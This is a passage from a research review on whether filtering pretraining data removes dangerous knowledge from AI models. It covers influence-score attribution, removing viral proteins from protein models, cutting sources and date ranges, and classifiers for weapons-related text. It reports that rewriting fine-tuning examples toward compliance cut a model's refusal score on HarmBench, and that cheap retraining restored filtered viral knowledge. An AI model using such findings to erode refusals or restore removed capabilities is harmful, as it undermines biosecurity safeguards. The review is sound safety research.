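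They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question for its answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. They attribute the lower figure to the larger model's questions being more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For mathematics, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

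A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used the same method on different numbers. Factual questions usually showed no such correlation. For every slope question, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that showed how to calculate a slope in code or equations. To check that similar wording did not explain the correlation, Ruis and colleagues used control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared.

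If this pattern extends to dangerous subjects, dropping a source should work better against rare facts than against general methods. Certain numbers might appear only in one database of measurements, but a model can learn a general method, such as how to design an experiment, from many sources, including examples about harmless materials. This is still a guess, because the evidence comes from tasks such as two-step arithmetic rather than laboratory skills, and Ruis and colleagues say that other kinds of reasoning need separate study.

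Even for a single factual question, the answer sometimes appeared in several of the 500 most influential documents, and often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in the training data for a model to memorise it. If so, removing one source could leave too few copies of a fact for the model to learn it.

They also sorted the influential documents by source. Wikipedia and trivia were prominent for facts, while mathematics, StackExchange, ArXiv and code were prominent for reasoning. StackExchange supplied about ten times as many of the top documents for reasoning as its share of the corpus would predict. But it was similarly over-represented among the documents that made the correct answers less likely, so the rankings do not show whether dropping it would make a model better or worse at mathematics.

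All these results come from a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that matter most for reasoning might be too rare to appear in it, in which case reasoning would depend on a few specific documents after all. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant.

### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole English part of C4, the public web corpus, and searched all 365 million passages rather than a sample. Their method, TrackStar, computes a compressed gradient for each passage, corrects it with an approximation to the Hessian, and scales every gradient to the same length. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages tended to rank highest.

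Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning. They tested whether the top passages stated the fact, using mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first passage always states the fact and 0.5 if the first one to state it is always ranked second. They also tested whether the passages affected the model. For this, they gave the finished model one more training step on each of the top ten passages and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

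| Method | Finds text that states the fact (mean reciprocal rank) | Change in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradients scaled to equal length, without the full Hessian correction | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Keyword search was twice as good at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer by more than twice as much. In a smaller search limited to Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the fact's probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

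Many of the influential passages made an answer more plausible without stating it. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have relied on the association between the name and Ethiopia. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a likely answer.

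The gap between the two tests is probably smaller than it looks. The second test measures the effect of one more training step on a passage, which is close to what a gradient score predicts, so it favours TrackStar. It also takes place at the end of training, when the model may already have learned all it can from the passages that state a common fact. Those passages could have mattered a great deal earlier in training. As models grew and trained on more text, the gap narrowed and TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that large models still drew on relevant text for simple facts, while their influences for other tasks became more abstract.

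The result means that even after a source filter removes every page that states a fact, a model may still give the right answer by guessing. Nationalities and languages are easy to guess from names, but the exact temperature for a chemical reaction is much harder to guess, so the problem should be smaller for such technical details. If a test contains only guessable questions, an effective filter could appear to have no effect.

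Keyword search can also fail because a passage can share all the important words with an answer and still not support it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) tested this with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, some paired with near-copies that kept the topic but left out the crucial facts. On average, the best existing search method placed the right article in its top ten 35.0% of the time, while a ranking model trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time. These scores measure how well each method finds the article that supports an answer, but they do not show which article changed the model.

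### Checking attribution by retraining

None of these studies retrained a language model from scratch to check its scores for pretraining documents. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blamed errors in the Hessian approximation and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

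Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the text containing that property. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since those answers plausibly depended on the removed text. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest attribution scores had the property. The models were small, used the GPT-2 architecture, and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

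The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right grammatical pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure for the largest model was only 30%, while keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best methods reached 35% in a corpus of openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia. That is far better than picking at random from the 5 million candidate sentences, but a developer who treated the top ten as the source of a fact would usually be wrong.

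Most of the other top sentences had some connection to the fact. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of them named only one of the two things the fact linked, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored well because scaling all gradients to the same length gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

The retraining may matter more for source filtering than the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both things in a fact, along with sentences that named only one of them if that one was fairly rare. Accuracy on facts with adequate support in the corpus fell by only 3.7 points from 18.8% for the openly licensed corpus, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% for Wikipedia.

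Those averages understate the loss, because filtering also corrected some wrong answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 supported facts. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%, but still chose the right answer from a list of candidates for the other 60%. Some of those right answers may be guesses based on associations, and some may come from sentences that used a name the filter did not recognise. The filter targeted each fact wherever it appeared, which dropping a single source would not do.

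### Predicting what happens when the data changes

A high score could still be useful if it helped developers choose which documents to delete. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples used to adjust a model after pretraining. They tried to change how often four open models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. For each model, they used influence scores to select 2.5% of the examples, then retrained the model with those examples deleted, doubled in weight, or given new responses.

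Deleting or doubling the examples selected using attribution scores had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses in those examples had a strong effect in the intended direction, usually larger than that of rewriting randomly chosen examples. The selected examples evidently mattered to the behaviour, but the scores could not be used to predict the effect of removing them.

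Their experiment on harmful requests shows how large the difference can be. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse such requests, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal gave 0.825, while deleting random examples gave 0.806. Rewriting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal so that they encouraged compliance lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631.

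A source filter deletes documents, so this is discouraging for anyone who hopes to choose sources by their influence scores. One explanation is that the model can learn the same behaviour from similar examples that remain. Rewriting avoids this problem because the rewritten examples teach a contrary behaviour. However, fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and deletion might have a larger effect in pretraining. There is little evidence from pretraining, but in one small pretrained model that Matlin and colleagues discuss, dropping the highest-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxic output by at most 10%.

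Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not apply to the others. A document's value also changes during training. Text that helped a model learn an ability may add nothing once the model has it, so a document that was important at the start can get a low score when the score is computed from the finished model.

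Matlin and colleagues still think attribution could help developers choose pretraining data, by revealing what useful or harmful documents have in common. A developer could build that property into a filter that takes little compute and use it on a new corpus without computing more influence scores. But developers already have strong alternatives, such as selecting text with a classifier or by how predictable it is to a model, or adjusting the shares of different domains. Some methods that use influence to choose data during training have beaten alternatives given equal compute, but others have done worse. Matlin and colleagues propose a test in which researchers would use attribution to find a property in one corpus, then use that property to select data from another. The methods that need less compute would get the same total budget as attribution, including its search for the property.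 If those methods did as well, attribution would not be worth the extra compute.

Such a search might suggest that a document's source matters, but Matlin and colleagues warn that its wording and structure can produce the same high score. If most of the influential documents for a dangerous answer came from one journal, the journal might be an essential source, or it might contain many texts in a style that the scoring method favours. To find out which, a developer would have to train a model without the journal and compare it with an unfiltered baseline.

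## What is lost when a whole source or labelled category is left out?

Several research groups have trained models with and without a labelled part of the data and measured the difference. The most thorough of these experiments used proteins instead of text. Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can remove a whole category by its label.

### Removing viruses from a protein model

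A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. Such models have sped up work in biotechnology, but one that predicts viral proteins well might help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually let anyone download the weights, which makes most safeguards easy to remove. Some developers therefore leave viral proteins out of the training data.

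Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested what this achieves. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, on a public database of about 50 million sequences. They made four cuts using the database's taxonomy labels, and each cut in the table also removes everything removed in the rows above it.

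| What the cut removes | Sequences removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Only the widest filter also removes proteins that are not labelled as viral. Maiwald and colleagues built it by searching the whole database for proteins that resemble a viral protein but are labelled as another organism's.

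They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and compared each one with an unfiltered baseline of the same size. All the models trained for the same number of steps. At 3 billion parameters, they tried only the two widest cuts.

They used three tests. In the first, they hid each amino acid in turn and measured the model's prediction error in nats, a unit based on the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In the second, they had the model rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The third test measured how well the model's internal signals predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

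This table shows how removing everything labelled as a virus affects error on viral proteins. The last column gives the additional error from also removing the relatives.

| Model size | Rise in prediction error (nats) | Change in rank correlation for mutations | Further rise in error without the relatives (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
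| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the model assigns about 16% less probability to the correct amino acid. The fall in rank correlation is large enough to rule out chance only in the two largest models. In the folding test, the largest model lost 2.8 percentage points of precision on viral proteins.

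The loss was also largely confined to viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, prediction error changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and the largest filtered model did slightly better on the folding test than the unfiltered model of the same size. Training on viral proteins evidently did little to help the models with other proteins.

Both the filtered and unfiltered models improved on viruses as they got larger, but the unfiltered models improved faster, so the losses from filtering grew with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without labelled viruses. The filtered models therefore kept 36% of the gain from scale (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they kept 99% of it.

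Larger filtered models were better at predicting viral mutations, even though they had never trained on a protein labelled as viral. Some of this improvement probably comes from rules that apply to proteins in every organism. The two largest filtered models lost less on tests of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable than on tests of how well the protein still works. This fits that explanation, since stability depends heavily on general physics. The 36% figure is imprecise because it rests on 31 sets of viral measurements and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

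### One family accounts for most of the loss

The effect was very uneven across viral families, which the averages don't show. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in prediction error at 3 billion parameters. The next family accounted for less than 7%.

The mutation test results follow the same pattern. Rank correlation fell by 0.342 on the six sets of measurements from Retroviridae, the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. The average fall across all 31 viral sets was 0.124, so the other 25 fell by about 0.07 on average.

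Retroviridae was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, by a wide margin. Families that the unfiltered model predicted better tended to show larger losses after filtering. Filtering can remove only what a model would have learned from the data, and for many families these models had learned rather little. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2 does poorly on viruses compared with other protein models. On the 18 viral sets for which they give absolute scores, the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model reached a rank correlation of only about 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the model trained without viruses or their relatives.

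A small loss can therefore mean that the filter failed or that the unfiltered model had learned little that filtering could remove. For most viral families in this study, the second explanation is at least as likely. A model that was better at predicting viruses might lose more from the same filtering, or it might learn more from the remaining proteins.

### Relatives that carry another label

The viral label misses relevant data, since removing the labelled viruses raised error less than removing their relatives too. The label-only cut produced 86% of the larger rise at 150 million parameters, but only about two-thirds at 3 billion. The label therefore became less adequate as the models grew, which fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw more on loosely related text. The gap was wider in the folding test, where the label-only cut lowered a 650-million-parameter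 model's precision on viral proteins by 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 points for the cut that included relatives.

Filtering out relatives of the labelled viral proteins removed 1.9 million more proteins, over four times as many as carried a viral label. Prediction error on non-viral proteins barely changed, staying within 0.006 nats of the baseline at every size.

When Maiwald and colleagues made narrower cuts, removing only some viral families from the 650-million-parameter model's training data, its predictions for the remaining families hardly got worse. They conclude that the model relied on a family's own data to predict that family, and did not readily generalise from others. But proteins from human-infecting viruses, which all four cuts removed, became harder to predict as the cut widened. For most of these proteins, the error rose by a further 0.098 nats between the narrowest cut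 and the widest.

The two results are compatible if relatives add little while a family's own proteins are in the data but become the best remaining evidence once those proteins are gone. The same thing happened with the two documents that stated the same fact in the toy example of influence scores. A developer who tests sources by removing one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

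### Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers have already released biological models with cuts like these. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite evidence from the ESM3 team that this omission substantially worsened the model's predictions of viral mutations but did little harm to its predictions for other proteins.

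The effect of the Evo 2 cut is harder to judge because there is no unfiltered version of the model to compare it with. If Evo 2 does badly on a viral task, the missing genomes may be responsible, or the task may be hard for models of this kind. Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered models such as Evo 2, but without an unfiltered version, nobody can say what fraction of that knowledge remains or how far the filter failed.

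GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering in biological models as a measure that slows or deters adversaries but does not stop them. The ESM-2 results support that view, because further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing.

### Removing parts of a text corpus

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran an older, cruder version of this experiment on text. They sorted the 22 labelled sources of the Pile, a public corpus, into nine groups, removed one group at a time, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on what was left. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions from different fields. The table gives the change in score compared with a model trained on the whole Pile.

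| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Academic (other papers) | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.2 | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 | −3.2 |

Removing PubMed hurt answers to biomedical questions more than removing any other source. But removing the academic papers did not hurt answers to academic questions, while removing Common Crawl hurt them badly. Even on questions about Wikipedia articles, removing Common Crawl did more damage than removing Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that plenty of academic information remains after the academic sources are removed.

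Another possible reason is that Common Crawl is by far the largest group, so removing it also took away the most text. Longpre and colleagues also note that their test questions may not demand more scientific rigour than Wikipedia and the web provide. A model could lose much specialist knowledge from research papers and still answer such questions. Small differences in the table mean little because each score comes from a single model. Removing social media, which made up about 1% of the Pile, lowered the score on one group of web questions by 3.7.

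PubMed is the most useful case for someone who wants to keep a field out of a model, because its label identifies a subject as well as a source. Removing it reduced the model's performance on biomedical questions only slightly more than removing Common Crawl did. Much of what the model learned about biomedicine seems to have come from outside the biomedical literature.

### Leaving out sites that forbid crawling

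In a newer experiment, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered by a label with almost no connection to subject matter. They asked what a model loses if its developer respects every site that forbids AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the crawl, so the corpus contained many pages from sites that had since opted out. They removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. News, science and health sites were among the largest losses.

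They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each version. Average accuracy on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with the full corpus and 42.8% without the sites that had opted out.

To simulate a wider boycott, Fan and colleagues also removed every page from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. Average accuracy was 42.6%. Scores did not fall even on questions about recent changes to facts and about political claims, where news should help most. They attribute this to republished articles and to other sources that contain the same facts.

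The opt-outs did make the model worse on facts that usually appear in tables, lists or databases, and on questions altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that the first loss comes from missing science and medical pages, where such formats are common, and the second from missing newspapers. But when they put news articles back into training, they found no consistent benefit, so the newspaper explanation has little support.

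Medicine was the clearest exception. In a second set of experiments, Fan and colleagues continued training a model that had seen only permitted pages, this time adding back one kind of forbidden page. For a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding medical pages raised accuracy on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news pages, or mathematics and science pages, had no comparable effect on tests of those subjects.

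The medical gain did not appear in a model trained on only 100 billion tokens. The effect of filtering on ESM-2 also grew during training. At 650 million parameters, the gap in viral prediction error between the unfiltered model and the one trained without labelled viruses nearly tripled between the first checkpoint and the last. A short trial run may therefore make a cut look less effective than it would be in a full-length run. Specialist sources matter more once a model has learned what it can learn from any source.

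Fan and colleagues also checked what the model had lost from one publisher, the New York Times. They gave each model the openings of 12,800 articles and compared its continuations with the originals. The average longest word-for-word match fell from 23.1 to 21.3 when the training data excluded the sites that had opted out. On 1,000 factual questions drawn from the same articles, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 27.5%. The researchers treat this as a loss of knowledge specific to the newspaper, but a difference of 14 questions out of 1,000 could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the model knew less.

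### Training only on text from before a cutoff date

Date is another label that developers can use without judging content. Economists want models with a strict date cutoff so that a model tested on forecasting past events can't remember them. Historians want models that reflect how people wrote and thought in an earlier period.

Cutting data by date changes what models can do. Longpre and colleagues trained four models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Models did worse on tests from years further from their training data, even after fine-tuning on examples from the test year. The effect was clear at 1.5 billion parameters and close to zero at 20 million, in line with the ESM-2 results.

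Leaving out all text after a cutoff date can remove knowledge of later events very cleanly. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text available by its cutoff date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a test of later versions that can follow instructions. These models named the right US president in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and correctly completed 76 of 80 statements about major events. They got nothing right about presidents or events after their cutoffs. The test was small and covered only very famous facts, so it could miss rarer leaks, although famous facts are also the most likely to leak.

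Older text has proved harder to date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, though with some wrong dates. It had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues say such knowledge can get in through modern documents with the wrong date in their catalogue records, or through later introductions and footnotes in old books. They had run a classifier over the corpus to catch anachronisms, but it missed some.

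In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks of post-1913 knowledge to probable sources. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. It still stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. For a journal or other series, the date in the library's record could be the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that discussed Czechoslovakia passed the filter because the series started in 1882. The likely source for the Civil Rights Act was the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

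Luo and colleagues also measured how common such leaks are. They described 1,744 historical events to several models trained on old text and asked each model to explain them. The table shows how often an answer contained a correct, specific detail that was not in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
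| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The cut removed nearly all knowledge of later events, even from talkie, the most knowledgeable of these models. TimeCapsuleLLM's lack of knowledge about later events is poor evidence that its filter worked, because the model knew almost nothing about earlier events either. As with the viral families, a test of whether filtering removed knowledge works only on a model good enough to have learned it from unfiltered data.

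In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and audited the corpus for later text. Among nearly 4,000 scans from outside the Polish digital libraries, Kocur found 13 from collections that hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. A second source, an online library of literature, classified works by literary period, so modern translations of old novels counted as old, including a Polish translation of Proust from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that post-1918 text from this library still makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the finished corpus.

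Searching for modern words alone would not have solved the problem. Kocur had to drop "stalin" from the list of telltale words because it appeared as a surname in newspapers from 1914. Scanning errors also turned medieval dates into modern ones, such as 1289 into 1989.

Even though some later text remained in the training data, Kocur's largest model predicted words from after 1918 much less well than words from the period. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. The date of a scanned book comes from a catalogue and may be wrong. Kocur points out that born-digital text avoids much of this problem because it is dated when it is published.

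### When a cut by label removes knowledge

The size of a cut does not reliably predict its effect. For the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, removing 0.11% of the protein database caused most of the loss on viral proteins seen under any cut. Removing roughly 12% of a web corpus, including more than a thousand news publishers, did not change general knowledge. The effect seems to depend on whether the same knowledge is available elsewhere in the corpus and how closely the label matches the content.

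Filtering by date reliably removes later facts if the dates are correct, because no text written in 1913 can report what happened in 1964. The leaks came from misdated documents, and better records would prevent most of them. More accurate labels would not have helped with the news publishers, because Fan and colleagues removed the sites they meant to remove, but other sites told the same stories. The viral label falls between these cases. It follows biology closely, but similar proteins occur in other organisms, and the models learned something about viruses from those.

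Leaving out specialist journals probably wouldn't remove most dangerous knowledge from the text, because other sources explain much of what the journals report. In this respect, such knowledge is probably more like news than like future events, which no remaining source describes. None of the text experiments tested this directly, because they measured general, medical or historical knowledge, not the details that would matter for a weapon.

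The most effective cut in any of these experiments used content as well as labels, because Maiwald and colleagues had to compare the sequences themselves to find the viruses' relatives.

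## Do filters that read the text do better than filters that go by source?

A filter that reads each document can catch target text on any site and keep harmless documents from the same site as dangerous ones, but it can also misclassify documents. Three research groups have built such filters, trained language models on the remaining text, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. Two groups worked on knowledge related to weapons, and the third used medicine as a stand-in.

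### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues tried six classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three were the keyword list, the word-pair classifier and the small fine-tuned model. Two more used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, each with a different version of a written definition of harm. The last compared how well an ordinary model and one adapted to weapons text predicted a document. If the adapted model predicted the document much better, the document probably had content similar to the weapons text.

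They had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the same model trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. On these documents, Claude with the written definition had an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model had 0.94.

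Chen and colleagues then used the small model to filter a pretraining corpus and trained models in pairs, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. They topped up the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points.

They describe this as a 33% reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The calculation counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

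(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering removed 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That advantage was small, so small errors change the percentage a lot. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The unfiltered model had learned little that a filter could remove, as with many of the viral families in the protein study.

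With the filter set at the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, in predicting prose and code, or in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects they considered most at risk. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

### Why the best classifier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues also built a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude and the written definition. Claude had the best test score, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered baseline.

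They suggest that the test documents were too unlike the pretraining corpus. A classifier can sort exam answers written by one language model well and still do badly on forum threads, scanned reports and patents. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas the small model learned from labelled examples.

The filter's design may also explain part of the rise. A two-step filter normally removes a document only if both classifiers flag it. If this one worked that way, Claude could only return flagged documents to the corpus, and it may have returned the ones the model learned most from. The rise was also small enough that it could be due to chance. Adding the keyword list, which flagged documents independently, brought no consistent benefit, probably because the small model already caught most of the documents the list flagged.

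A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its F1 score on convenient test documents. Chen and colleagues read samples of the text their filter flagged and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but not its recall.

### *Deep Ignorance* and its list of keywords

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a web corpus. The last 50 billion mixed more web pages with academic papers, Wikipedia, StackExchange and worked instructions. They targeted knowledge of biology related to biological weapons, which they measured with the biology questions in WMDP.

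Their filter begins with keywords. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of the PubMed papers collected for WMDP as examples of the target domain. The model then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. They removed terms that were common in general biology papers, which left 6,178, such as "phlebovirus" and "virological surveillance". The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms.

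The stricter version of the filter deletes every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and selects which to delete. This lowered the share removed from the final stage to 4.96%. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for every combination of the two versions. Guessing would score 25% on either target test.

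| Filter on web text | Filter on final stage | Target, options shown | Target, options hidden | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75 | 25.19 | 56.22 |

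The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the models lost 35% to 50% of the baseline's advantage over guessing, calculated as Chen and colleagues did. All four filters worked about equally well, and the classifier's main benefit was that it kept more harmless text in the training data.

The general scores should be interpreted with some caution. The highest average, 57.88%, is highest mainly because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy rose from 47.08% to 54.05%. Removing virology is unlikely to improve that skill, so the gain probably comes from chance or from the documents that replaced the deleted ones. None of the four tests focuses on biology, the part of the retained domain that such a filter is most likely to damage.

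### Keeping models from guessing the answers

The two target columns differ because models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options.

They dealt with this in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. On the dropped questions, the unfiltered model had scored 73.33% and the model with the strictest filter 49.14%. Second, they ran a test in which the model never saw the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately after reading the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its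 choice. They excluded 197 questions from this test because they make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two finished models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on 98,764 more documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their keywords flagged. Both models gained about two points, with the unfiltered one reaching 45.62% and the filtered one 35.83%, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

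Chen and colleagues used WMDP without these corrections. Some of the score that their filtered model kept probably came from such shortcuts. If so, their 33% understates how much knowledge the model lost.

### A source inside the content filter

The *Deep Ignorance* filter judges documents by content, but all its keywords came from one source, a set of PubMed papers that WMDP's creators had selected. Some of those papers were also the basis for questions in the WMDP test. This overlap probably makes the filter look better than it would on dangerous knowledge that those papers leave out.

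Because scientific papers were a narrow basis for a filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to train the classifier. They also added labels for about 75,000 web pages. Even so, a classifier trained on examples can learn something other than what the examples were meant to represent. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports a similar problem with quality filters, which developers train to recognise text like a small set of good documents. Training on the text these filters select improves models' test scores, but doesn't necessarily make the models better at predicting the good documents.

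On a set of labelled test documents, the keywords had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Precision there can be roughly estimated from another of their filters, which deleted a document flagged by the keywords only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being target text. That filter removed 0.94% of the web documents, while the keywords alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the documents that the keywords removed were harmless.

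The classifier also made mistakes, partly because O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold at only about 1% to avoid missing target text. For example, it deleted a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a StackExchange question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also deleted a set of French translations, perhaps because its training text was all in English.

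### Cutting tokens instead of documents

The basketball article shows the weakness of deleting whole documents, since at most a sentence or two of it concerned a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether removing smaller pieces of text works better. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep, because small models learn too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and trained on educational web pages.

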